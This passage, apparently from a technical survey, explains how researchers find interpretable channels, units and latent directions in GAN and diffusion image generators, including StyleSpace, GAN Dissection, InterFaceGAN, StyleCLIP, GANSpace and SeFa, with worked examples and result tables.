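DCI scores individual coordinates, which puts W at a disadvantage. Rotating W and adjusting the affine maps to match would leave the images unchanged, so there is little reason to expect the axes of W to line up with factors. Each axis of S scales one feature map, and the generator applies its nonlinearity to each map separately, so these axes have a special role in the computation. Part of the gap between the scores of W and S therefore reflects how convenient their coordinates are. W has an informativeness of 0.97, so it does encode the attributes, but a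 user needs directions that combine many coordinates to control them.

The comparison between S and W+ is the weakest of the set. Wu and colleagues made each W+ code by joining 18 unrelated codes, which produced less natural faces, and only 25 attributes had enough examples. S scored 0.63 on disentanglement and W+ scored 0.54. Alaluf and colleagues tried the same with StyleGAN3 but discarded the result as unreliable, because the classifiers did not work well on such unnatural faces.

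### What single style channels do

To find channels that act on one part of the picture, Wu and colleagues calculated which pixels respond most to a small change in each channel, across 1,000 images. They compared these pixels with the regions that a segmentation network labelled as hair, mouth and so on. They counted a channel as locally active if the same region matched best in most of the images, and at least twice as often as any other region.

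| Training images | Locally active channels | All feature-map channels | Share | Most common regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 1,871 | 6,048 | 30.9% | clothes, hair |
| Cars | 913 | 5,952 | 15.3% | windows, wheels |
| Bedrooms | 421 | 5,376 | 7.8% | bed |

Most of these channels were in the middle layers. None of the 3,040 colour-conversion channels acted locally.

Not every channel that acts locally has a clear meaning. Wu and colleagues examined the ten most localized channels for each of nine regions and judged 62 of the 90 meaningful, though they described this judgement as subjective. The count ranged from 4 of 10 for ears and necks to 10 of 10 for eyebrows. Some of the meaningful channels were very specific, with separate channels controlling an ear's visibility, its shape and the presence of an earring.

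To find a channel for a named attribute, Wu and colleagues started with a set of example faces that have it. For each channel, they measured how far the examples lie from the average face, in standard deviations, then divided the absolute value of the mean difference by the spread of the differences. If grey-haired faces are on average 2 standard deviations from the average face on one channel, with a spread of 0.5, that channel scores 4, while a channel with a mean of 0.2 and a spread of 1 scores 0.2.

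They ranked the channels in this way for 26 attributes, using 1,000 examples of each, and inspected the top 30 by eye. They found a single-channel control for 16 attributes, including smiling, lipstick, glasses and grey hair, and for 14 of those the top-ranked channel worked. In tests on three attributes, 20 examples were enough to put a working channel among the top five more than 92% of the time, provided the search covered only channels that act in the right region. *Motion Transfer-Enhanced StyleGAN for Generating Diverse Macaque Facial Expressions* (2025) uses the same procedure to look for channels that open and close a macaque's mouth and eyes.

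The other ten attributes stayed entangled. Wu and colleagues attribute this to correlations in the faces of big lips with skin colour, high cheekbones with smiling, and bags under the eyes with eye size. They found no single channel for youth, but did find separate ones for wrinkles, glasses and grey hair, which all correlate with age, so "young" is arguably several factors.

The figure of 16 out of 26 depends on some choices. Wu and colleagues had already removed 14 of the original 40 attributes as too rare, too subjective or too neutral. Black hair and blond hair share one channel, and they list the earring control as entangled with gender. But their search by region found channels for arched and bushy eyebrows that their search by examples had missed, so a failed search doesn't prove that no channel exists. Edits using their channels changed other attributes less than edits along directions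 from two earlier methods, as measured by attribute dependency.

### Matching units to objects, then switching them off

Style channels scale feature maps, which earlier work had studied directly. *GAN Dissection* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) examined individual feature maps, which it called units, in ProGAN generators trained on scenes such as kitchens, bedrooms and churches.

The first stage, dissection, identifies units that match objects. The procedure enlarges a unit's map to the size of the image and marks every location above a threshold. A segmentation network marks the pixels that belong to an object, such as a table. The score is the intersection over union (IoU), the number of pixels with both marks divided by the number with either. If the unit's marks cover 300 pixels, the tables cover 300 and 150 of these overlap, the IoU is 150/450, or 0.33. One unit in a dining-room generator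 reached 0.34 for tables of many colours, shapes and materials.

Bau and colleagues accepted a match when the IoU was at least 0.05 and the pixel accuracy was above 0.75. Two areas of 300 pixels with an IoU of 0.05 share only about 29 pixels, so many of the matches may be loose. As a check, they asked people to describe the 512 units in one layer of a living-room generator. For 201 units, at least half of the descriptions used the same word. The automatic method confidently labelled 154 of those units, and its label matched the people's word for 104. Naming a unit from only its top images can give the wrong label. People who saw the images that activated one unit most called it "sofa", but the automatic method, which used 1,000 images, found that the unit mostly marked ceilings.

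Object units were concentrated in the middle layers, as StyleSpace's local channels were. The first layer had almost none, and units from the tenth layer onward matched materials, edges and colours.

A match between a unit and an object does not establish that the generator uses the unit to draw the object. Trees in photographs of churches often stand beside the building, so a unit that responds to the area beside a building would overlap with trees even if later layers did not use it to draw them. Units can also be redundant. In the dining-room generator, 31 units in one layer matched tables or parts of tables, and switching off any one of them might have no effect.

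So the second stage intervenes. Bau and colleagues set a group of units U to zero at some locations, which gives an image x_a, and set the same units to a fixed high value, which gives x_i. Everything else in the layer stays the same. The average causal effect on an object class c is

$$\delta_{U \to c} = \mathbb{E}\big[s_c(x_i)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[s_c(x_a)\big]$$

where s_c records whether the segmentation network finds the object at those locations. If trees appear when the units are on and vanish when they are off, the units cause trees, because nothing else differed between the two images. A correlation with some third thing cannot produce this result.

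Trying every group of 20 units out of 512 would take far too long. The method instead gives each unit a coefficient between 0 (untouched) and 1 (fully switched), then adjusts all the coefficients by gradient descent to maximise the effect, with a penalty on large values. The units with the highest coefficients form the group.

Switching off 20 units removed most of the people, curtains or windows from generated conference rooms. Tables and chairs shrank but rarely disappeared, and windows were also hard to remove from bedrooms. Bau and colleagues suggested that the generator has learned no alternative to objects that almost every training image contains. This is another form of the missing-combination problem, since a generator trained only on conference rooms with chairs does not need to represent the chairs separately from the room.

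Switching on the same 20 door units produced doors that matched each building's size, orientation and style, but had no effect in the sky or on trees. The later layers evidently suppress a door that doesn't fit its surroundings. A unit's effect can therefore depend on where it is switched on, and averaging over all locations hides this.

The most practical result was a way to reduce visible flaws in generated images. In about ten minutes, a person could pick out 20 units that were most active on visibly broken images. Switching these off lowered FID from 43.16 to 27.14, while switching off 20 random units left it at 43.17. People preferred the repaired image to the original 72.4% of the time. The FIDs were measured on images selected because they strongly activated the faulty units, so the improvement across the generator's full output was smaller.

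### Sparse features in newer generators

Some objects are represented across dozens of units, which suggests that single units may be the wrong thing to study. A sparse autoencoder instead learns a large dictionary of directions and reconstructs the activations at one layer as a sum of a few of them. Each dictionary entry is a feature, with an activation that measures how strongly it is present and a direction that a user can add to the layer's activations.

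In 2025 and 2026, researchers applied this method to image generators mainly in diffusion models. They again found that a feature can match a concept without causing it to appear. *CASL* (2026) notes that high activations in diffusion models often reflect several correlated attributes at once, so it uses labelled concepts to align the features, then tests each one by changing the activations and observing the output. *Supervised sparse auto-encoders for interpretable and compositional representations* (El Harzli, Wallner and colleagues, 2026) also supervises the features. Applied to the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5, its method reconstructed images with combinations of concepts that were absent from its training, which plain GANs have trouble doing.

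*D-Scope* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough test. It trained 150 sparse autoencoders on two diffusion models that, like a GAN, generate an image in one step. A user types a phrase such as "red dress", and the method finds the feature whose most activating image patches best match the phrase. It then adds that feature's direction to the layer, only at locations inside the dress.

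Good reconstruction was a poor guide to useful features. One autoencoder explained 99.97% of the variance in its layer but used only 1.5% of its dictionary. The steering benchmark had 1,000 cases and compared single-feature edits with an edit that used the full difference in activations between the original image and one generated from a prompt describing the desired result. With the best dictionaries, a single feature achieved 78% to 86% of the full edit's gain in the target region. These figures are optimistic because Xu and colleagues chose the best strength for each case.

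The single features were not reliably more precise than the full edit. On the model SANA-Sprint, single features from every dictionary changed the image outside the target region slightly more than the full edit did. On the other one-step model, single features changed it less. Xu and colleagues suggest a plausible reason: the method selects a feature by the patches that activate it, but the feature's side effects depend on what its direction adds to the layer.

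## Latent directions found with labels

Style channels and units lie inside the generator, but a user can also look for a latent direction in the space of input codes. If some of the generated images are labeled for a property, a simple way to look for its direction is to compare the codes of images that have the property with the codes of images that lack it.

### Arithmetic on faces

Radford, Metz and Chintala (2015), in *Unsupervised Representation Learning with Deep Convolutional Generative Adversarial Networks*, introduced DCGAN, an early convolutional GAN whose code is 100 uniform random numbers. They borrowed an experiment from research on word vectors, where the vector for "king" minus the one for "man" plus the one for "woman" is closest to "queen". *Generative Adversarial Networks and Adversarial Autoencoders* (2021) describes the version for faces. If the code of a man without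 glasses is subtracted from that of a man with glasses, and the code of a woman without glasses is added, the generator turns the result into a woman with glasses.

The results were unstable with a single code for each of the three concepts, but consistent with the average of three codes for each. Radford and colleagues did not explain the difference, but it is probably because of the variance of the combined code. Combining three independent codes gives every coordinate three times the variance of an ordinary code, so the generator receives an input unlike those it was trained on. Averaging three codes for each concept first divides the variance by three, which returns it to the ordinary level.

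They also subtracted the average code of faces looking one way from that of faces looking the other way, using four averaged samples. Adding multiples of this "turn" vector to the codes of random faces turned those faces. This is better evidence than the glasses example, because the vector worked on codes that were not used to compute it. But the evidence is a selection of pictures, with no count of how often the arithmetic fails. *GANspection* (2019) repeated the arithmetic on ProGAN and got a smiling man from a smiling woman, a neutral woman and a neutral man, again judged by eye.

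Labels make it possible to average over more examples. *Sampling Generative Networks* (2016) describes a smile vector, the mean code of smiling faces minus the mean code of the others. The first smile vectors also made faces more feminine, because only 42% of the men in the data were smiling, compared with 58% of the women. With equal numbers of men and women, the smiling group would be 42% male and the other group 58% male, so the smile vector would include 16% of the difference between the average woman and the average man. Balancing the number of men and women in each group before averaging removed the problem.

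### InterFaceGAN

Shen, Gu and colleagues (2019), in *Interpreting the Latent Space of GANs for Semantic Face Editing*, turned this idea into a general procedure called InterFaceGAN. It needs a finished generator and an attribute classifier, and does not retrain the generator:

1. Draw 500,000 random codes and generate an image from each.
2. Score every image with attribute classifiers for pose, smile, age, gender and glasses.
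3. For each attribute, keep the 10,000 codes with the highest scores and the 10,000 with the lowest. Classifiers make more mistakes on ambiguous faces, such as middle-aged ones when the attribute is age.
4. Fit a linear support vector machine (SVM) to 70% of these codes. An SVM finds the flat boundary that separates two groups with the widest margin. The other 30% serve as a test.
5. Take the boundary's normal, the vector perpendicular to it, and scale it to length 1. Call it n. To edit an image with code z, generate G(z + αn), where α sets the strength of the edit.

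The large sample supplies enough faces with glasses, which are rare, and makes the estimated direction more accurate. Suppose codes are 512 independent standard normal numbers, and a boundary separates the codes of the half of faces that have some property from the rest. The mean codes of the two groups differ by 1.6 along the boundary's normal. With only three codes in each group, chance differences in the other 511 directions add up to a length of about 18, so the estimated direction is mostly noise. With 7,000 codes in each group, they add up to about 0.4.

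On ProGAN, the boundaries classified the held-out codes almost perfectly, but were much less accurate on the 480,000 codes that step 3 had set aside:

| Accuracy of the boundary (%) | Pose | Smile | Age | Gender | Glasses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out codes with extreme scores | 100.0 | 96.9 | 97.9 | 98.7 | 95.6 |
| All remaining codes | 90.3 | 78.5 | 75.3 | 84.2 | 80.1 |

The lower row is the better guide to ordinary faces, though some of its errors may come from the classifiers. The 80.1% for glasses is not impressive, because always answering "no glasses" would also be right most of the time.

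People can also supply the labels. Shen and colleagues marked 4,000 faulty images by hand and fitted a boundary between good and faulty ones. Moving latent codes along the boundary's normal repaired some of the visible faults.

### Why a small step is enough

A code of 512 independent standard normal numbers has a length of about √512 ≈ 22.6. Its component along any fixed direction n is also a standard normal number, so it lies between −2 and 2 about 95% of the time. Nearly every code is therefore close to any given boundary through the centre, compared with the code's own length.

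Suppose the code for a face without glasses has a component of −1.5 along the glasses normal n. Adding 3n changes that component to 1.5 and moves the code across the boundary. The components in the 511 perpendicular directions stay the same, so the length of the code does not change. The new code is as typical as the old one, so the generator should still produce a realistic image.

This holds for any direction whatever. It explains why an edit can cross a boundary without leaving the familiar part of the space, but gives no reason for glasses to have a flat boundary in the first place. Shen and colleagues assume that the classifier's score is proportional to the component along the normal:

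$$f(G(z)) = \lambda\, n^{T} z$$

Here f is the score and λ is a positive constant. The accuracies in the table and the edits roughly support this. The edits changed pose smoothly even though the SVM had learned only to separate left from right.

The approximation becomes inaccurate over long distances. Fewer than one code in a million lies more than 5 units from a given boundary, and when Shen and colleagues moved a face's code beyond about that distance along the gender direction, the face no longer looked like the same person. *GAN "Steerability" without optimization* (2020) notes that straight paths can end in regions of low probability, and lists curved paths that others have proposed to avoid those regions. Zhou describes StyleFlow, which replaces the straight line with an invertible neural network and edits faces more precisely.

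### Removing a second attribute

If two scores depend on the code in this linear way, their correlation across random images equals n₁·n₂, the cosine of the angle between their normals. On ProGAN, the cosine between age and gender was 0.49, and the correlation between their scores on generated faces was 0.42. The figures were 0.52 and 0.47 for gender and glasses, and 0.38 and 0.35 for age and glasses. Pose had a cosine and a correlation close to zero with every other attribute. Older people and men wear glasses more often in the training photographs, and the generator has reproduced this pattern.

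Moving a code along the age direction therefore also makes the face more masculine. Shen and colleagues correct this by subtracting from n₁ the part that points along n₂:

$$n_1 - (n_1 \cdot n_2)\, n_2$$

Suppose the unit normals are n₁ = (1, 0) for age and n₂ = (0.6, 0.8) for gender. Their dot product is 0.6, so the new direction is

$$(1, 0) - 0.6\,(0.6, 0.8) = (0.64, -0.48)$$

A step along the new direction, which has length 0.8, leaves the gender score unchanged, since 0.6 × 0.64 − 0.8 × 0.48 = 0, and changes the age score by 0.64 instead of 1. To age the face as much as one step along n₁ would, the user has to move 0.8/0.64 = 1.25 units. To protect several attributes, one subtracts the projection onto the subspace that their normals span.

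The closer together the normals are, the farther the edit has to move. If their cosine is c, the distance is 1/√(1 − c²) times as long. This factor is 1.17 at the measured cosine of 0.52 and 3.2 at 0.95. At 0.99 it is 7.1, which takes the edit past the distance at which faces lose their identity. The subtraction at 0.99 also leaves a vector only about 0.14 long, so small errors in the two fitted normals can account for most of it. If the normals coincide, nothing is left. Shen, Yang and colleagues (2020) state this limit in *InterFaceGAN*, the longer journal version, and add that two attributes rarely share a subspace in a high-dimensional space. That holds for random directions, but these directions come from training data in which attributes occur together.

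The projection also protects only the attributes the user lists. When Shen and colleagues changed gender while holding glasses and age fixed, the hair in one edited face blended into the background, because neither condition covered the boundary between hair and background.

In StyleGAN's W space, subtracting the glasses component from the age direction fails for another reason. The fitted normals for the two attributes are already nearly perpendicular there, so the subtraction changes almost nothing. Moving along the age direction still adds glasses to some faces, which shouldn't happen under the linear model. Shen and colleagues suggest that codes in W follow a more complicated distribution and that linear boundaries may be inaccurate there. Perpendicular normals therefore don't guarantee disentangled edits. Long-distance edits still worked better in W than in Z, and Shen and colleagues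 found smaller side effects on other attributes when they re-scored the edited faces.

Another approach is to balance the data before fitting the boundary. *Multi-Attribute Balanced Sampling for Disentangled GAN Controls* (2021) selects generated images so that every combination of attributes is equally common. Three yes-or-no attributes give eight combinations, and in such a sample, age or gender would not help a boundary separate faces with glasses from faces without them. The number of combinations doubles with each added attribute, and there may be too few images of the rare ones, in which case one can generate more images or repeat the rare ones. Performance declined gently when the balance was imperfect. *Image Counterfactual Sensitivity Analysis for Detecting Unintended Bias* (2019) balanced smiling and gender in a similar way to build directions for testing face classifiers.

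### Steerability walks

For some properties a computer program can supply the supervision. Jahanian, Chai and Isola (2019), in *On the "steerability" of generative adversarial networks*, looked for directions that imitate ordinary image edits such as zooming, shifting and recolouring. They draw a code z, generate the image, and edit it with a conventional program. Then they adjust a single vector d until moving the code along d gives the same result:

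$$d^* = \arg\min_{d}\; \mathbb{E}_{z,\alpha}\Big[\mathcal{L}\big(G(z+\alpha d),\; \text{edit}(G(z),\alpha)\big)\Big]$$

The loss 𝓛 compares the two images pixel by pixel, and α sets the size of both the edit and the step. For a twofold zoom, the program crops the middle of the image and enlarges it. For a shift, it moves the image sideways and leaves a blank strip, which the loss ignores, so the generator must fill it. When Jahanian and colleagues moved a daisy down, BigGAN drew sky above it, and when they moved it up, BigGAN drew grass below. They trained each direction on 20,000 codes and used the same direction for all of BigGAN's ImageNet categories.

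The walks had limits, which varied by category. FID rose sharply for vertical shifts beyond 150 pixels and for zooms beyond about eightfold. A Persian cat stopped growing at a certain size, and the walk could not rotate a pizza. The same colour direction turned red sports cars blue but left fire engines red, and most fire engines in ImageNet are red.

Jahanian and colleagues tested whether the training data set the limits. For 100 randomly chosen categories, they measured the spread of a property in the real photographs (its standard deviation) and the distance between the average images at the two ends of the walk. They kept the step size small enough for the images to stay fairly realistic. The two quantities were correlated for every property, both for straight walks and for curved ones, in which a small network chooses the next step from the current code:

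| Correlation between spread in the data and reach of the walk | Brightness | Horizontal shift | Vertical shift | Zoom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight walk | 0.59 | 0.28 | 0.39 | 0.37 |
| Curved walk | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.60 |

Laptops appear at many sizes in ImageNet, and generated laptops can be zoomed much further than generated robins, which appear at similar sizes in the data. Categories that vary more in the data can generally be shifted further, but the squared correlations imply that this variability accounts for only 8% to 36% of the differences between categories. The introduction's claim that a property can shift "in proportion to" its variability is therefore too strong.

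In a second experiment, Jahanian and colleagues trained small DCGANs on handwritten digits, with and without edited copies of the digits in the training set. The walks came closer to the target edits when the copies were included, and closer still when the generator and the direction were trained together, with the edit loss added to the GAN loss. This supports a causal link, at least for digits. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, none of the three versions produced realistic edits, and joint training did worst.

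Curved walks came closer to the requested zoom than straight ones but raised FID more, so they were not clearly better. The side effects of an edit also depended on the generator. In StyleGAN's W space, a colour direction could produce green faces, which don't occur in the data, without changing the rest of the picture. In BigGAN, changing the brightness of an erupting volcano made it dormant, and in ProGAN, zooming also altered the lighting.

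### Directions from text

Every method so far needs a classifier or an editing program for each property. Patashnik, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *StyleCLIP*, replaced these with a sentence. They used CLIP, a network trained on 400 million pairs of images and captions, which turns pictures and text into vectors in one shared space, where a picture lies close to text that describes it. They tried three ways of connecting it to StyleGAN2:

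| Method | What it computes | Preparation | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimization | a new W+ code for one image and one prompt | none | 98 seconds |
| Mapper | a W+ step that depends on the image | 10–12 hours per prompt | 75 milliseconds |
| Global direction | one direction in S for all images | 4 hours, once | 72 milliseconds |

The optimization searches for a code whose image has a CLIP embedding close to the prompt's, with penalties for moving far from the original code and for changing the person's identity as judged by a face-recognition network. The mapper is a network that learns to make the same kind of change in one pass. For each of the eight prompts tested, its steps for different faces were similar, with an average cosine between 0.73 and 0.84, which suggested that a single direction per prompt might be enough.

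To find that direction, the user names a target and a neutral version, such as "a sports car" and "a car". CLIP encodes each phrase in 80 standard sentences, such as "a bad photo of a car", and the normalised difference between the two averages is a direction Δt in CLIP's space. For each style channel c, Patashnik and colleagues then generate 100 pairs of images, with the channel raised by five standard deviations in one image and lowered by five in the other. If Δi_c is the change in CLIP's space between the images in a pair, the channel's relevance to the prompt is the average of Δi_c · Δt. The final direction sets every channel whose relevance falls below a threshold β to zero.

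The user can control entanglement through the threshold β. With a high β, the prompt "grey hair" changes only the hair, while a lower β also changes wrinkles and the shape of the face. The user may want a low β for a broad property like age.

When edits were matched by how much they changed the classifier's score, the global directions preserved the rest of the face as well as StyleSpace's channels did, while InterFaceGAN's lipstick edit sometimes changed the person's identity. This comparison covered three attributes and relied on example images. Patashnik and colleagues also found that the generator's training data limited which edits worked. Tigers became lions easily, but turning them into wolves was less successful. Zhou judged that labels or classifiers give the best edits when available, and that text-guided edits remain hard to disentangle.

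### Where the method went

By 2026, text-guided editing had largely moved to diffusion and flow models. The survey *Instruction-based Image Editing* (2026) places the combination of GANs and CLIP among the early approaches and describes it as limited to narrow subjects such as faces and unstable to optimize.

The same problems persist where people still use it. *Training-Free Disentangled Text-Guided Image Editing via Sparse Latent Constraints* (2025) examined PPE, a text-guided editor for StyleGAN2, by asking it to give a man bangs. Besides the hair, the edit changed the coarse layers tied to gender and face shape and the fine layers tied to makeup. Bangs are far more common on women in the training data.

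Fitted boundaries remain useful for simpler jobs. *Generative Texture Diversification of 3D Pedestrians for Robust Autonomous Driving Perception* (2026) uses SVM normals on w codes to vary features such as beards on the faces of simulated pedestrians. The step size depends on the distance to the boundary, so a face that clearly lacks a beard gets a larger push than one that nearly has one. Hyun and colleagues applied StyleCLIP to their transformer GAN, GAT, and reported smooth, meaningful edits, but their evidence is a set of pictures.

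Such directions are harder to find in diffusion models. *SCALEX* (2025) attributes this to their many generation steps and several inputs, and notes that directions in the space of text prompts mostly reflect associations in language. The methods transfer best to diffusion models that have a compact code. *Controlled Face Manipulation and Synthesis for Data Augmentation* (2026) fits linear predictors of facial muscle movements to the codes of a diffusion autoencoder, uses the predictors' weights as edit directions, and projects out properties such as glasses.

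*Latent-Identity Tuning in Text-to-Image Personalization Models* (2026) compares two older ways of finding directions, SVM normals and differences of means, on the vectors that represent a person's identity in a text-to-image model. SVM normals worked better for fine changes such as rosy cheeks, and differences of means worked better for large ones such as baldness or a beard. The paper suggests that an SVM may rely on a few highly informative dimensions, enough to separate two groups but too few to produce all the changes that go with a beard.

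Other systems control edits with a slider. *FlowSlider* (2026) describes Concept Sliders, which trains a small adjustment to a diffusion model's weights for each concept. The size of the adjustment sets the strength of the edit. FlowSlider gets a similar slider from an existing flow-based editor without further training. *SliderEdit++* (2026) traces these sliders back to the latent directions of GANs, and one of its aims is to make several sliders act independently.

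## Latent directions found without labels

Supervised searches find only the directions that someone thought to look for. Between 2018 and 2021, several groups instead computed directions from a trained generator first and then examined what each one does. Without labels, a method needs another rule for choosing directions. The published rules favor directions along which the latent codes vary most, directions that the generator amplifies most, or directions whose effects a second network can tell apart. All of them assume that directions that score high on these measures tend to be meaningful to people.

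### Directions of greatest variance

Härkönen, Hertzmann and colleagues (2020), in *GANSpace*, used principal component analysis (PCA). PCA finds the direction along which a cloud of points spreads most, then the perpendicular direction with the most remaining spread, and so on. It is useless on the input z, which spreads equally in all directions. StyleGAN's mapping network reshapes the cloud, so the procedure there is short:

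1. Draw a million random codes z and compute w for each.
2. Run PCA on the w codes. This gives 512 perpendicular directions, the columns of a matrix V.
3. Edit an image by generating from w + Vx, where x is a list of 512 slider settings that all start at zero.

This takes about two minutes on a good desktop computer. BigGAN has no mapping network, so its version runs PCA on the output y of the generator's first linear layer and then carries the result back to z. Each sample j has a coordinate x_j^k along component k, and a least-squares fit on a new set of codes finds the latent direction that goes with that component:

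$$u_k = \arg\min_{u} \sum_j \big\| u\, x_j^k - z_j \big\|^2$$

To test whether the leading components are special, Härkönen and colleagues took a StyleGAN2 model of cats, fixed the first eight PCA coordinates and randomised the other 504. The pose and camera angle stayed roughly constant while the cat and the background changed. Randomising the first eight and fixing the rest had the opposite effect. When they instead fixed eight randomly chosen directions, almost everything could still change. In all the models they explored, only about the first 20 components produced large changes in layout and viewpoint.

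High-variance components can still mix attributes. In the face model, the first component controls mostly gender, but the second mixes gender with head rotation. Applying the second component only to the first three layers gives a purer rotation. Some of the most specific controls came from much lower-ranked components, such as the 58th, which whitens hair when applied to three middle layers.

PCA also has a built-in tendency to mix correlated factors. Suppose W stores age and glasses along two perpendicular axes, each with variance 1, and the two have a correlation of 0.35, as their scores did on ProGAN's faces. The covariance matrix is then

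$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.35 \\ 0.35 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

and its principal components are (0.71, 0.71), with variance 1.35, and (0.71, −0.71), with variance 0.65. The first ages a face and adds glasses. The second ages it and removes them. Neither controls one property, and the result would be the same for any positive correlation, however weak, as long as the two variances are equal.

In real generators, Härkönen and colleagues found directions that changed several attributes at once, probably because those attributes occurred together in the training photographs. Making a car sportier also put it on an open road, and making it more of a family car put it in woods or city streets. Rotating a dog often opened its mouth. One end of the gender control seemed to place the person in front of a microphone.

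### Directions that the weights amplify

Shen and Zhou (2020), in *Closed-Form Factorization of Latent Semantics in GANs*, skipped the sampling and worked from the weights alone. Their method, SeFa, starts from the first step that acts on the code, which in most GANs is an affine map y = Az + b. Moving the code by αn changes y by αAn, whatever z was. If An is zero, the image cannot change at all, so SeFa looks for the unit vector n that makes An as long as possible. The squared length is

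$$\|An\|^2 = n^{T} A^{T} A\, n$$

and its maxima over vectors of length 1 satisfy AᵀAn = λn. The directions are therefore the eigenvectors of AᵀA, and each eigenvalue λ is the squared length of An. Take

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A^{T}A = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 4 \\ 4 & 5 \end{pmatrix}$$

The eigenvalues are 9 and 1. A unit step along the first eigenvector, (0.71, 0.71), changes y by (2.12, 2.12), which has length 3. A unit step along the second, (0.71, −0.71), changes y by a vector of length 1. A unit step along the first coordinate axis changes y by a vector of length about 2.24. SeFa would list (0.71, 0.71) first.

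For StyleGAN, A is the matrix that turns w into styles. To affect certain layers, a user stacks those layers' matrices into one larger matrix. The calculation takes less than a second.

*OptGAN* (2022) describes SeFa as approximately PCA on the weights, where GANSpace is PCA on the codes. The two give identical answers if the coordinates of z are independent with variance 1. The covariance of y is then AAᵀ, which for the matrix above again has entries 5 and 4. Its first principal component is (0.71, 0.71), and the least-squares fit back to z gives a multiple of (0.71, 0.71). So GANSpace and SeFa should agree on BigGAN's first layer, apart from sampling error. They differ in StyleGAN because GANSpace uses only the distribution of w and SeFa uses only the weights applied to w.

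Neither PCA nor SeFa uses the generated image, so the directions they find depend on the arbitrary scale of each latent coordinate. If StyleGAN's mapping network doubled one coordinate of w and the style matrices halved the weights applied to it, every image would stay the same, but the two methods would generally return different directions.

Shen and Zhou compared SeFa with the supervised InterFaceGAN on ProGAN's faces. They moved 2,000 codes along each direction and measured the average change in the scores of an attribute classifier:

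| Direction for | Method | Pose | Gender | Age | Glasses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pose | InterFaceGAN | 0.53 | −0.06 | −0.09 | −0.01 |
| Pose | SeFa | 0.51 | −0.11 | −0.07 | 0.02 |
| Gender | InterFaceGAN | −0.02 | 0.59 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| Gender | SeFa | 0.02 | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.09 |
| Age | InterFaceGAN | −0.03 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.08 |
| Age | SeFa | −0.07 | −0.25 | 0.34 | 0.10 |
| Glasses | InterFaceGAN | −0.01 | 0.37 | 0.19 | 0.24 |
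| Glasses | SeFa | 0.02 | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.09 |

SeFa matches the supervised method on pose, the easiest of the four attributes. Its gender direction also ages the face almost as much as it changes gender. Its rows for gender and glasses are identical, so its closest match for glasses was apparently the gender direction. Shen and Zhou explain that glasses are not a large variation and so do not meet SeFa's objective. The premise fails here, because glasses are obvious to a viewer even though they count as a small variation under that objective. The failure depends on the generator, since SeFa did find a direction in StyleGAN that removed glasses. InterFaceGAN's glasses direction also works poorly, as it changes gender more than glasses.

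Shen and Zhou also asked ten annotators about the top 50 directions for each group of layers in five StyleGAN and StyleGAN2 models. For the two lowest layers, the annotators counted only 9 to 15 of the 50 as causing an obvious change or as meaningful, depending on the model, and the counts were higher for later layers. SeFa is therefore likely to return many directions with no visible use.

### Directions that a second network can tell apart

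The third rule uses the images. Voynov and Babenko (2020), in *Unsupervised Discovery of Interpretable Directions in the GAN Latent Space*, noticed that moving along a random direction usually changes several properties at once, so the effects of different directions look similar. They therefore searched for directions whose effects are easy to tell apart, hoping that each would change one factor.

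The generator stays fixed. Training adjusts K directions d₁ to d_K and a second network, the reconstructor R. At each step the program draws a code z, a direction number k and a signed step size ε, then generates one image from z and another from z + εd_k. The reconstructor receives both images and guesses which direction the program used and how far it moved. Directions and reconstructor train together to minimise

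$$\mathbb{E}_{z,k,\varepsilon}\Big[ L_{cl}(k,\hat{k}) + \lambda\, |\varepsilon - \hat{\varepsilon}| \Big], \qquad (\hat{k},\hat{\varepsilon}) = R\big(G(z),\, G(z+\varepsilon d_k)\big)$$

L_cl is the cross-entropy, and λ is 0.25. If R gives the right direction a probability of 0.9 and predicts a step of 2.6 when the true step was 3, the loss is −ln 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.4 ≈ 0.21. The steps range from −6 to 6, with a minimum size of 0.5 because tiny steps hardly alter the image.

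The second term, the regression term, penalises a trivial solution to the first, which is a direction that turns every image into the same fixed picture. Such a direction is very easy to recognise but useless. Because every step along it ends in the same picture, the reconstructor cannot recover the step size, and the regression term stays high. Voynov and Babenko got such collapsing directions with λ = 0, while with λ = 2 most directions produced the same effect, such as zooming. They also had to fix each direction's length at 1, because a very long vector also causes this collapse.

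Their evaluation was unusually careful for this literature. Eleven assessors with a background in machine learning or computer vision each drew ten random codes. For every direction, they saw the images produced by shifting each code along it from −8 to 8. They judged whether the direction had a consistent effect across the codes and whether it changed a single, easily interpreted factor. A direction scored 1 if it met both criteria and 0 otherwise. The assessors also rated random directions and coordinate axes on the same codes.

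| | Handwritten digits | Anime faces | CelebA-HQ faces | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Reconstructor accuracy** | | | | |
| Random directions | 0.46 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.76 |
| Coordinate axes | 0.48 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.66 |
| Learned directions | 0.88 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| **Human rating** | | | | |
| Random directions | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| Coordinate axes | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.66 |
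| Learned directions | 0.47 | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.69 |

The accuracy rose on all four datasets, as expected, since training maximises something very close to it. The human ratings rose a great deal on digits and anime faces, but only from 0.29 for random directions to 0.30 for learned ones on CelebA-HQ faces, and from 0.66 for BigGAN's own coordinates to 0.69 for learned directions on ImageNet.

Directions can therefore be easy to tell apart without being interpretable. On anime faces, the reconstructor could tell random directions apart 85% of the time, yet the assessors found none of them interpretable. On ImageNet, the coordinate axes had the lowest reconstructor accuracy but more than three times the human rating of random directions. As with contrastive training, this happens because a consistent mixture of factors is as easy to recognise as a single factor.

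The accuracy is also a poor guide for choosing settings. On digits, removing the regression term left the accuracy at 0.88 but lowered the human rating from 0.47 to 0.27. On ImageNet, searching for 15 directions gave an accuracy of 0.99 and a rating of 0.30, while searching for 120 gave 0.85 and 0.69. With few directions, the task is so easy that training does not push each direction towards a single factor.

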